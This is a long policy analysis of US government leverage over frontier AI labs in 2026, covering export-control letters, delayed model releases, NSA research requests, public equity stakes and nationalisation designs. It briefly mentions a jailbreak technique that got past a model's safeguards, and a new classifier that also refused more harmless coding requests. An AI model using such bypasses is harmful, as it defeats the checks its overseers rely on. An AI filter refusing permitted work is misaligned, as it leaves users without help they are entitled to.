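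Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly often to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) identified two legal grounds for Lutnick's letter: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation covering goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

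Applying either to Fable required a broad reading of the law. Mayer Brown's lawyers pointed out that the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The department had also said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, because the user never receives the software. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. The government's best reply is that US law already counts sharing controlled technical knowledge with a foreigner inside the country as an export, and a capable model can supply that kind of knowledge. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* calls the result a grey zone.

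On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 Act, and whether other models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026)). Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada also sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

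Anthropic disputed the danger as well. In its tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others can easily check it.

The department let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside official testers, and computing power for government research. Some of these commitments extended work Anthropic was already doing, but the government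 still had more access after the dispute than before it.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable was still offline. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

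OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Lutnick on 24 June. Axios reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure the relevant agencies had tested and approved the model, while Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* describes a warning not to release it without approval. The limited preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer".

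CAISI did further testing, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began. When reports called this a green light, a White House official objected that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies decided when to release their models (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). No export order or other legal command is known to have caused the delay. The official was right about the law, but OpenAI staggered the release even though it had told the government it preferred not to.

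### Why a voluntary scheme can bind

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026) asks how voluntary the review can be after what happened to Fable. Kessler came close to answering in July, when a congressman asked him what would make the next lab come forward. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not come forward.

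Export letters give US officials strong leverage over AI labs. Officials can send one privately, with immediate effect and without sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The letter formally restricts only foreigners, but a lab that cannot tell its users' nationality has to shut out everyone, including Americans. Labs could weaken this leverage by verifying who their users are, although they would still lose their foreign market.

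Government contracts also put pressure on labs to agree, because a lab that turns down one agency's request may be selling to several others. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in February showed how a disagreement over terms can spread to the rest of a company's business. Officials also have something to offer labs, since they help choose which partners get a new model first.

Official disfavour can also harm a company more generally. The order took Anthropic's two newest models offline only weeks after the company had filed confidentially to go public at a valuation above $900 billion. OpenAI's two-week delay was minor by comparison. Axios concluded that AI companies now "need to keep the government happy".

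Fear explains only part of the labs' restraint. Anthropic held back Mythos in April before any order existed, and OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before the Fable letter. Cooperation does not guarantee a lab protection from government action, as Anthropic found. But review lets a lab hear the government's objections before launch, when addressing them is much easier than withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people.

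### From releases to research

By the autumn, officials were also trying to influence what labs researched. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The NSA asked both companies to pause this research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Weeks later, on 2 December, the NSA issued a public warning urging a move to newer encryption.

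VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". According to the article's text, which interstice (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong, Google had reported similar but lesser progress, it was unclear whether every lab had paused, and intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. In a summary, interstice highlighted the claim that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If that is accurate, the agency has exercised something close to a veto. That would be hard to reconcile with the White House's insistence in July that companies decide for themselves, but the claim is weak evidence for so large a conclusion.

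Anthropic and OpenAI's *Joint statement on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, neither confirmed the request nor announced a pause. The companies said that they had reported the weaknesses promptly, that the public faced no immediate threat, and that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They defended testing models for such abilities, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time. In a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*, they said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exact timelines.

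Careful security researchers normally withhold the details of a flaw until people can fix it, even when nobody asks them to, so the companies' silence doesn't prove that the NSA controls their research. A request to stop looking for flaws goes beyond that normal practice. The June order covers who gets finished or nearly finished models first, and doesn't address which questions a lab may study.

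Secrecy law could make some such requests mandatory. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must keep an invention secret if a defence agency finds that disclosing it would harm national security, even if the inventor has no connection to the government. Secrecy orders last up to a year, and officials can renew them. Inventors can claim compensation for an order, but those who break one risk up to two years in prison. However, the Act works through patent applications, and a lab that discovers a mathematical weakness in a cipher has little reason to apply for a patent.

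Classification has a different gap, because officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. That excludes most of what a private lab finds with its own money. The main exception is nuclear weapons design information, which the Atomic Energy Act can make secret no matter who produces it. Congress has created no equivalent for AI or cryptography. If a lab team works closely with the NSA, the terms might give the government control over the team's results, which would make them easier to classify. An order against publishing independent research would face a serious First Amendment challenge.

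A similar dispute, over cryptography research, was settled informally. In 1978 the patent office put a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew it within months, after academics protested. In 1981 a study group set up by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily show cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them.

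### The case for review and the objections to it

A developer has a commercial reason to think its model is ready, and it lacks officials' intelligence about who might misuse it. Government testers can use that intelligence, and early access gives hospitals, banks and utilities time to repair flaws before attackers have the same tools. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a law made the process transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

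The two cases from the summer offer little evidence that review has yet made the public safer. Fable came back with a filter against a technique that, according to Anthropic's tests, gave attackers nothing new. Axios's account of the extra two weeks of testing on GPT-5.6 mentions no flaw that OpenAI had to fix. Testing can be worthwhile even when it finds nothing, but an open-ended ban is then harder to justify.

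Critics in both parties object that officials are making up the process as they go. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that officials now make major policy through private letters to single companies. When the Fable dispute began, government and industry had no agreed way to judge the severity of a jailbreak (a method of bypassing safeguards). One person familiar with the matter told Axios that a common scale might have prevented the export controls. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it. The critics have a strong case for better rules, but not for having no review.

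The charge of favouritism is harder to assess. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted speculation that the administration had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labelled a supply-chain risk. Anthropic received an order and OpenAI only a request, but officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and they slowed OpenAI's launch too. The difference may be due to timing and to which company agreed. The larger problem is that outsiders can't tell, because the threshold is classified, the framework is unpublished, and officials approved OpenAI's early customers one at a time. Amazon also builds its own models, so its part in the Fable case would raise questions about rivals using the process against each other even if its researchers acted in good faith.

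Review may also help foreign developers who publish their weights. The Cairo Review essay argues that discretionary intervention by Washington makes open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to customers who want a supplier that nobody can switch off. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls depend on physical chokepoints, which software lacks. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable on the disputed tasks, comes from a Chinese lab outside Lutnick's authority. This objection to review is weaker for abilities that open models do not yet have. In the July tests of simulated network attacks, the strongest closed models still did far better than Kimi K3, so a short delay before release could give defenders a head start. Customers can plan around a delay of known length, but an overnight shutdown with no stated end gives them a reason to keep a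 Chinese model in reserve.

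## The US government as a shareholder in AI companies

Pre-release review gives officials influence over an AI company but no share of its earnings. President Trump's administration has also been acquiring stakes in private companies since his second term began in January 2025. By late 2026 it had acquired stakes in more than 40, including chipmakers and mineral producers but no frontier lab. OpenAI has reportedly offered the government 5 per cent of its shares, and Trump has said he might want stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to take half of every large AI company.

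### What comes with a stake

An ordinary share carries a claim on a company's profits and a vote at its shareholder meetings. A large investor can often also negotiate a seat on the board, a veto over certain decisions, or access to information that other shareholders don't get. A government can obtain any of these rights without the others.

The US government receives part of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from certain sales to China without owning shares in either chipmaker, according to *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. The government can also veto plant closures at US Steel, a power it got without investing any money. It owns almost a tenth of Intel but has no seat on the board.

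Anthropic has separated these rights even further among its own shareholders. Its founders hold a single share that carries just over half the votes but no claim on profits. Another share lets an independent trust choose most of the directors. The trustees are also entitled to advance notice of certain major board decisions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

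### The Intel deal

On 22 August 2025 Intel agreed to issue the Commerce Department up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, for $8.87 billion. Congress did not have to approve new spending. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, shows that $5.7 billion came from grants Intel had already won under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme for making defence chips.

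Intel therefore gave up shares for money that the government had promised as grants. In return, it got the CHIPS money sooner and with most of the original conditions removed. The government paid $20.74 a share for the CHIPS portion and $20.00 for the Secure Enclave portion, an average of $20.47, which was below the market price.

The Secure Enclave shares are in escrow until Intel receives the matching payments. If the programme ends for any reason before Intel has received all the money, the government gets half of the remaining shares for nothing and Intel cancels the rest.

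The government must vote its Intel shares for the board's nominees and follow the board's recommendations on other proposals. It can vote as it likes on anything that would breach the agreement, stop Intel from meeting its obligations, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government. The last exception could be broad, because the government is also Intel's customer and regulator. On ordinary matters, the government's votes strengthen Intel's management against its other shareholders. The government also has no special right to information, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Government Takes 9.9% Stake in Intel in $8.9 Billion Deal*.

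The government also received warrants, which give it the right to buy another 240.5 million shares later at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 per cent within five years.

The warrants would make a sale of the foundry very expensive, though they do not forbid one. By late October 2026 the government's Intel shares were worth about $41 billion, down from a peak of $61 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. That implies a price of roughly $95 a share. If Intel sold the foundry at that share price, the government could buy shares worth nearly $23 billion for $4.8 billion, and Intel's other shareholders would bear the difference.

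On paper, the government's Intel stake is a mostly passive investment, and CSIS thinks the terms ease some fears of undue influence. The way the government obtained it is less reassuring. Intel board papers unsealed in a shareholder lawsuit describe a Commerce Department lawyer telling Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The finance chief was also told that "rejection will have consequences" (Primack, 2026, *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*). The papers give only Intel's account of the conversations, and the full meeting notes remain sealed. Still, the papers suggest that the government had considerable power over Intel before it owned any shares.

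Since then the government has also used its influence to seek customers for Intel. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Patterson and Mallaby cite a New York Times report of these calls in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast. An ordinary shareholder with a tenth of Intel could make the same calls, but the government also issues export licences that the executives' companies need.

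The legal basis of the deal is unsettled. Intel warned investors that a court or Congress could later find the transaction unauthorised, and the company is being sued on the grounds that only Congress can let the government become part-owner of a listed company. Patterson and Mallaby say a House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would create a legal framework for such stakes, including those the government already holds.

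### Control and revenue without ordinary shares

US Steel granted the US government a golden share in 2025 to win approval for its $14.1 billion sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The share lets the government block plant closures and some other business decisions. The Intel deal was almost the reverse, giving the government an asset worth tens of billions of dollars but very little formal say. At an AI lab, a golden share could cover the sale of the company, the location of its data centres or the release of a model. Deutscher (2026) wrote in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* that it was unclear whether officials would seek a golden share.

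The arrangement with Nvidia and AMD is closer to a fee for an export licence than to a shareholding. In 2025 the administration approved Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. That December it allowed sales of the more powerful H200 for 25 per cent, according to *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* instead estimates the government's share under a January 2026 licensing rule at 15 to 20 per cent.

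A share of revenue pays the government on every sale, even if the company makes a loss. It gives the government no vote at Nvidia and no money from its much larger business elsewhere. But it creates a conflict of interest, because the government now earns money when it approves exports that it restricts on national-security grounds.

In November 2026 Trump also influenced a decision normally left to a company's directors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after revelations about his relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, and the board's chair had said the company did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance spent a weekend lobbying for his return. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reports that directors were assured Huang was not the target of a Justice Department investigation. Trump told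 the Wall Street Journal he had promised that the administration would not punish Nvidia for possible export-control or securities violations if it rehired Huang. On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate him.

Trump said afterwards that he had "convinced them", which may exaggerate his role. CBS News reported that directors were already telling the White House privately that they were serious about bringing Huang back. But Mollman's *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* reported that Nvidia said its board had relied on input from "senior levels of the United States government" in concluding that he posed no security risk. The government had no Nvidia shares to vote, and its influence came from its power to investigate and prosecute.

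Trump has since suggested buying into Nvidia as well. On 23 November he worried that a purchase might expose the government to charges of insider trading, but the next day he said it was "probably not too late". By 1 December he had not raised the idea with the company. One practical obstacle, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, is that Nvidia has no comparable CHIPS grants that the government could convert into shares.

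### OpenAI's offer and Trump's response

OpenAI approached the White House about a government stake more than a year before the idea became public. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, also proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share in AI's growth. The Financial Times reported on 2 July that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5 per cent of the company. Altman wanted other leading labs to put similar stakes into a government-run fund.

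Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so 5 per cent would be worth $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each of about 340 million Americans. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 5 per cent of their value each year, each person would get about $6 a year. OpenAI has since sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which would raise the stake to $70 billion and the annual payment to about $10. A fund would need much larger holdings to raise household incomes noticeably.

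Altman's stated reason is that Americans should share in AI's gains. Mallaby suspects a commercial motive. He thinks OpenAI's finances are weaker than they look, and that a government stake would signal to investors that Washington would help it win contracts and stay solvent. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) describes something closer to a payment to keep the president from attacking the industry. The Intel case gives some support to both suspicions, since officials pressured Intel before the deal and found it customers afterwards. Altman could have either motive and still sincerely want to share the gains.

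Trump has been enthusiastic about the idea but vague about the terms:

- On 5 June he told reporters that making the public a partner in AI "would be a beautiful thing", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*.
- On 10 June he said he would meet "12 or 15 executives" to discuss "giving back something to the public".
- In an interview with TIME, reported on 1 October, he answered "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

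The executives who met Trump at the end of September signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and security. As of early December, there is no sign that any lab has agreed to transfer shares. The last detailed reports on OpenAI's talks, in July, said they were at an early stage and that the plan might need an act of Congress. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to a Reuters source quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

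### Senator Sanders's levy

Sanders would make the transfer compulsory and ten times as large. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in shares, on the stock of AI companies with at least $200 million in annual receipts. Broadband Breakfast reported that at a company such as Google, which has many other businesses, the public would get a stake only in the AI business.

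The shares would go into a fund that Sanders estimates at $7 trillion. It would pay out 5 per cent a year, or more than $1,000 per person. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund, according to Newsday. Sanders is also seeking a say in the companies' decisions. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his office, says the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public.

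The public might end up with less than half of each company. *An End to AI Competition*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute that opposes the bill, notes that companies would have to pay the tax with newly issued shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares. If the tax is half of its existing shares, the company issues 50 new ones and the public owns 50 out of 150, or a third. To give the public half, it would have to issue 100. Existing investors would keep all their shares in either case, but each share would represent a smaller part of the company.

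The bill had no number when Sanders released its text on 18 June. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it has not become law. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill in January and Trump could veto it. Trump is interested in public stakes, but he might not accept a compulsory transfer of half of each company to a fund run by an independent commission.

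David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the Sanders plan as nationalisation that would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". His criticism also partly applies to a negotiated 5 per cent stake, especially if the administration favours the companies it partly owns.

### The "national champions" label

The administration is also preparing to favour AI companies without taking shares in them. In mid-November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick would soon name more than two dozen companies as AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Hindustan Times article *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* lists the possible benefits as faster export licences, government support abroad and access to federal financing.

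In return, the companies would help assemble packages of American chips, models and other products for foreign buyers who might otherwise choose Chinese suppliers. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026) reports that a federal notice makes any assistance conditional, so the label doesn't guarantee help. The reports mention no transfer of shares or votes. But a company that builds its foreign sales around fast licences would have more to lose by refusing a later request from the Commerce Department.

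If Anthropic is on the list, as expected, the Commerce Department would be promoting the company's models to foreign buyers while the Pentagon excludes them from its own systems as a supply-chain risk.

### What a public stake in Anthropic could decide

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public at an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, so the government could buy a stake on the open market without the company's consent. A 5 per cent stake would cost about $75 billion at that valuation, but the shares on sale carry little power over the company. The table draws on Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which describe the company's prospectus.

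| Class | Main holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Public investors | Yes | 49.9% in total on general matters |
| **F** | Company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on general matters, from one share |
| **T** | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| **E** | Employees other than founders | No | Limited matters only |
| **N** | Strategic business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires |

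Class A shares carry 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so a government that held 5 per cent of them would have about 2.5 per cent of the vote, and one that held half would have just under 25 per cent. Even if it bought every Class A share, including those the founders own, the founders would outvote it by 50.1 per cent to 49.9. The founders can't split their vote, because a majority of the seven decides how to cast the whole 50.1 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

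A government with a large stake in Anthropic could not elect a director against the founders' wishes, dismiss the chief executive or make the company accept the Pentagon's contract terms. It would have no say in choosing the majority of directors, whom the trust appoints. It could collect dividends and sell its shares at a profit. Delaware law also generally gives a class of shareholders a separate vote on charter changes that would damage that class's rights, so a government with most of the Class A shares could probably block some of these changes.

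The government's position would improve only slightly if the founders left. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will serve staggered three-year terms once the founders' special share disappears. A large shareholder would therefore need years to replace even the directors it could vote on, and the trust would still choose the majority of the board. For now, the founders have more power than the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

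A government that wanted to run Anthropic would therefore need the founders' share or the trust's share, neither of which has any claim on profits. It could not buy these on the stock market, but Congress could pass a law that transferred them or overrode the company's voting rules. Sanders's bill would need such a provision to have its intended effect, because a commission with half of Anthropic's Class A shares could not block anything on its own. Anthropic has considered that its trust's share might end up with someone else. The company's rules would still require directors to follow its public-benefit purpose, but a new holder could choose directors who interpreted that purpose very differently.

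### Rescue as a route to ownership

The US government has acquired much larger stakes in companies that were about to fail. Patterson recalls that during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 it ended up with about 92 per cent of the insurer AIG and 60 per cent of General Motors.

The US government acquired its stakes in AIG and GM in return for emergency loans. The Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion in exchange for a claim on almost 80 per cent of the company, and the government's share rose in a later restructuring. GM went through bankruptcy, its old shareholders lost nearly everything, and the Treasury converted most of its loans into shares in a new company. AIG and GM had to accept majority government ownership because they had no other lender of that size, whereas a healthy company can bargain over a 5 per cent stake.

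The government treated both holdings as temporary, selling its last AIG shares in 2012 and its last GM shares in 2013. The Treasury lost more than $10 billion on GM, although CSIS presents the car rescue as evidence that public stakes can earn back their cost. The better argument for the rescue is that it saved jobs and suppliers.

Schneier and Sanders (Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, not the senator) propose that the government permanently take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them, and split each company in two. Public agencies modelled on the national laboratories would develop the models, while the computing operations would run like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated charges. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and researchers' pay would fall to civil-service levels.

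Schneier and Sanders expect the labs to struggle partly because rivals give away models that are only a few months behind. If that is right, the public would still have good AI after a collapse, and the government would have less reason to rescue the labs. Mallaby similarly says the disappearance of OpenAI probably wouldn't matter, since several other leading labs are American. Lower pay would also make it harder to keep the researchers, who are most of what the government would be buying. Schneier and Sanders's stronger argument is that a public lab could serve aims that a profitable company neglects, but this would justify founding one whether or not OpenAI fails.

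Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI looks close to needing a rescue. Anthropic has about $131 billion in hand and brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, according to thezvi, although it has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. OpenAI is at greater risk. It projected a $14 billion loss for 2026 in its own documents, but it has still been able to raise money.

An AIG-style rescue would also be harder to arrange now. Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has been unable to design an emergency loan for a single company, and Congress's 2008 rescue fund has closed. Unless officials found money in an existing programme, as they did for Intel, Congress would have to vote to bail out one of the world's most valuable start-ups.

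### Owner, customer and regulator

The best argument for public stakes is that they would give the public a share of the gains if AI replaces a lot of human work. Mallaby notes that the top 1 per cent of Americans own nearly a third of the country's wealth and the bottom half only 2.5 per cent. A shift of income from wages to profits would widen that gap. Senator Sanders adds that companies trained their models on the work of millions of people. The government already takes part of a company's profits through corporation tax, but a lab that reinvests everything may pay little tax for years while its shares rise sharply. If the government owned some of those shares, it would gain as they rose.

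Owning shares also exposes the public to losses. The government's Intel holding lost about $20 billion in value within weeks in autumn 2026, though it was still worth more than four times what the government had committed. Mallaby doubts that Washington will ever sell its Intel shares, and if it doesn't, taxpayers will see little of that paper gain.

The harder problem is that the government also buys from AI companies and regulates them. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Events in 2026 suggest how this could go wrong. In February the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic, and OpenAI announced a classified contract a day later. If the government had already owned 5 per cent of OpenAI, it would have been steering business towards its own investment.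 In June the White House would have been delaying a product from a company it partly owned, and officials might have been less willing to insist on the delay.

The financial temptation is fairly small. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5 per cent stake would lose about $4 billion, which is very little in the federal budget. The political temptation may be greater, because Trump regularly boasts about Intel's share price and would be embarrassed if a safety order reduced the value of a public holding. He also has a personal interest in some of these decisions. His financial disclosures show tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares, although the White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

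Altman's idea of equal stakes in every leading lab would remove much of the government's motive to favour OpenAI over Anthropic. The government would still have a reason to protect established labs from newcomers and free open-weight models, and to treat the whole industry leniently. A fund without votes, such as the one Kalash recommends, would keep politicians from using shares to influence what models produce, but they could still use export licences, contracts or investigations for that purpose, as they did with Nvidia's board. Public ownership would be safer if Congress also kept the fund's managers apart from the officials who license, test and buy AI, and required those officials to publish the reasons for their decisions.

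## Full takeover and a single state-run AI project

Even a 50 per cent public stake would leave private labs competing with one another under their own managers. A full takeover would put the government in charge of the work, either by acquiring the labs or by building a project large enough to replace them. No government has yet done this with a frontier lab. According to Futurism, OpenAI's Sam Altman has said it "might be better" if a government project built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at almost any mental task, though he thought this unlikely on the current course.

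### Three designs

The simplest design is for the government to buy all of a lab's shares with money from Congress. The lab would keep operating under government ownership. But the government would get only what the lab owns, and labs rent much of their computing power from cloud companies.

A merger under state direction could bring in the cloud companies too. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), perhaps in a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. The venture might deal with the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a slower version shared with US allies, who would start with a pilot project, invest more as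 they learned from it, and only then merge the remaining projects into it.

The government could also build its own laboratory and give it first claim on advanced chips. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes that the allocation power in the Defense Production Act (DPA) might let a president reserve enough compute to stop anyone else from training a frontier model. Private labs would then be unable to compete, even though their ownership had not changed. She adds that it is disputed whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

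| | Buying the labs | Merging them under state direction | State laboratory with first claim on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | Work for a new owner; those with shares receive cash and can resign | A core team of a few hundred moves to a secure site, with vetting, monitoring and less freedom to leave | Stay at private labs unless the state recruits them |
| **Model weights** | Pass to the state with the company | Go into the joint project, under the protection of intelligence agencies | Stay with the labs; the state trains its own model or licenses one |
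| **Data centres** | The state inherits rental contracts; cloud companies keep most of the buildings | Cloud companies join the venture and the state guards the sites | Owners stay the same, but officials decide whose work runs first |
| **Commercial customers** | Buy from a state-owned supplier | Get civilian versions of the most advanced systems after the military has dealt with urgent threats | Keep existing models but wait longer for new ones |

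Aschenbrenner is not very worried about the effect on customers. Boeing built bombers such as the B-52 with the military before it used the technology in the 707 airliner, and he expects companies to develop civilian uses of advanced AI in the same way. The comparison is weaker for AI because airlines did not depend on the bombers, while hospitals and banks already use the labs' models and their payments help fund the next ones.

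A state laboratory would disturb customers least at first, but it would start with little besides chips. Hallard (2026), in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, estimates that officials could reassign existing computing capacity within weeks, while new chip orders take months or years. A rival lab would know immediately how to use extra chips but would have more trouble with algorithms designed for another lab's model. The state also cannot seize knowledge that researchers have never written down. The government could therefore slow the private labs long before it could replace them.

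### Legal limits on seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers but answered to the government. Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief rather than on any statute. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 against him. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither authorized the seizure.

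Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. Truman was in the weakest position, because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants during labour disputes. A president who seized an AI lab by decree would have a similar problem, because Congress let the DPA's requisition power lapse in 1953, although that is a less definite refusal than voting it down.

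One old seizure power, in the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. It lets a president order goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, and take over the plant of a company that refuses to supply them. The Act refers to "articles or materials", which fits physical goods such as shells better than access to an AI model, and a model that the public also uses is hard to describe as exclusively military. A government that tried to use this power on an AI lab would be testing the law for the first time.

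Congress could avoid these problems by authorising a takeover itself, as it did when it put atomic energy under state control in 1946. The Fifth Amendment would then require "just compensation", which courts normally set at fair market value. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property under this rule, so the government would probably owe a lab money for copying its weights even if the lab kept the originals. The Court also said in *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961) that the government may not profit from a fall in value that its own threat to take the property has caused. For an AI lab, however, it would be hard to separate the effect of a threat from an ordinary fall in technology shares.

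Customers would have a much weaker claim than owners. During the First World War the government took a steelmaker's entire output of steel plate, and a company called Omnia lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government had frustrated Omnia's contract without taking it, and so owed nothing. A private lab might also get nothing if officials diverted computing power it had arranged to rent. It would also struggle to sue the cloud company, since the DPA protects suppliers that break a contract to obey a government order. A state laboratory with first claim on computing power could cost taxpayers far less than a purchase, largely because private labs and their customers would bear the losses.

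### What one lab would cost

Anthropic's expected valuation in its share sale is $1.5 trillion. Buying the whole company at that price would cost about $4,400 for each of 340 million Americans, or roughly a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year. If the government borrowed the money at 4.5 per cent, it would pay about $68 billion a year in interest. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion at the time, or perhaps $35 billion in today's money. Buying Anthropic alone would cost around forty times that.

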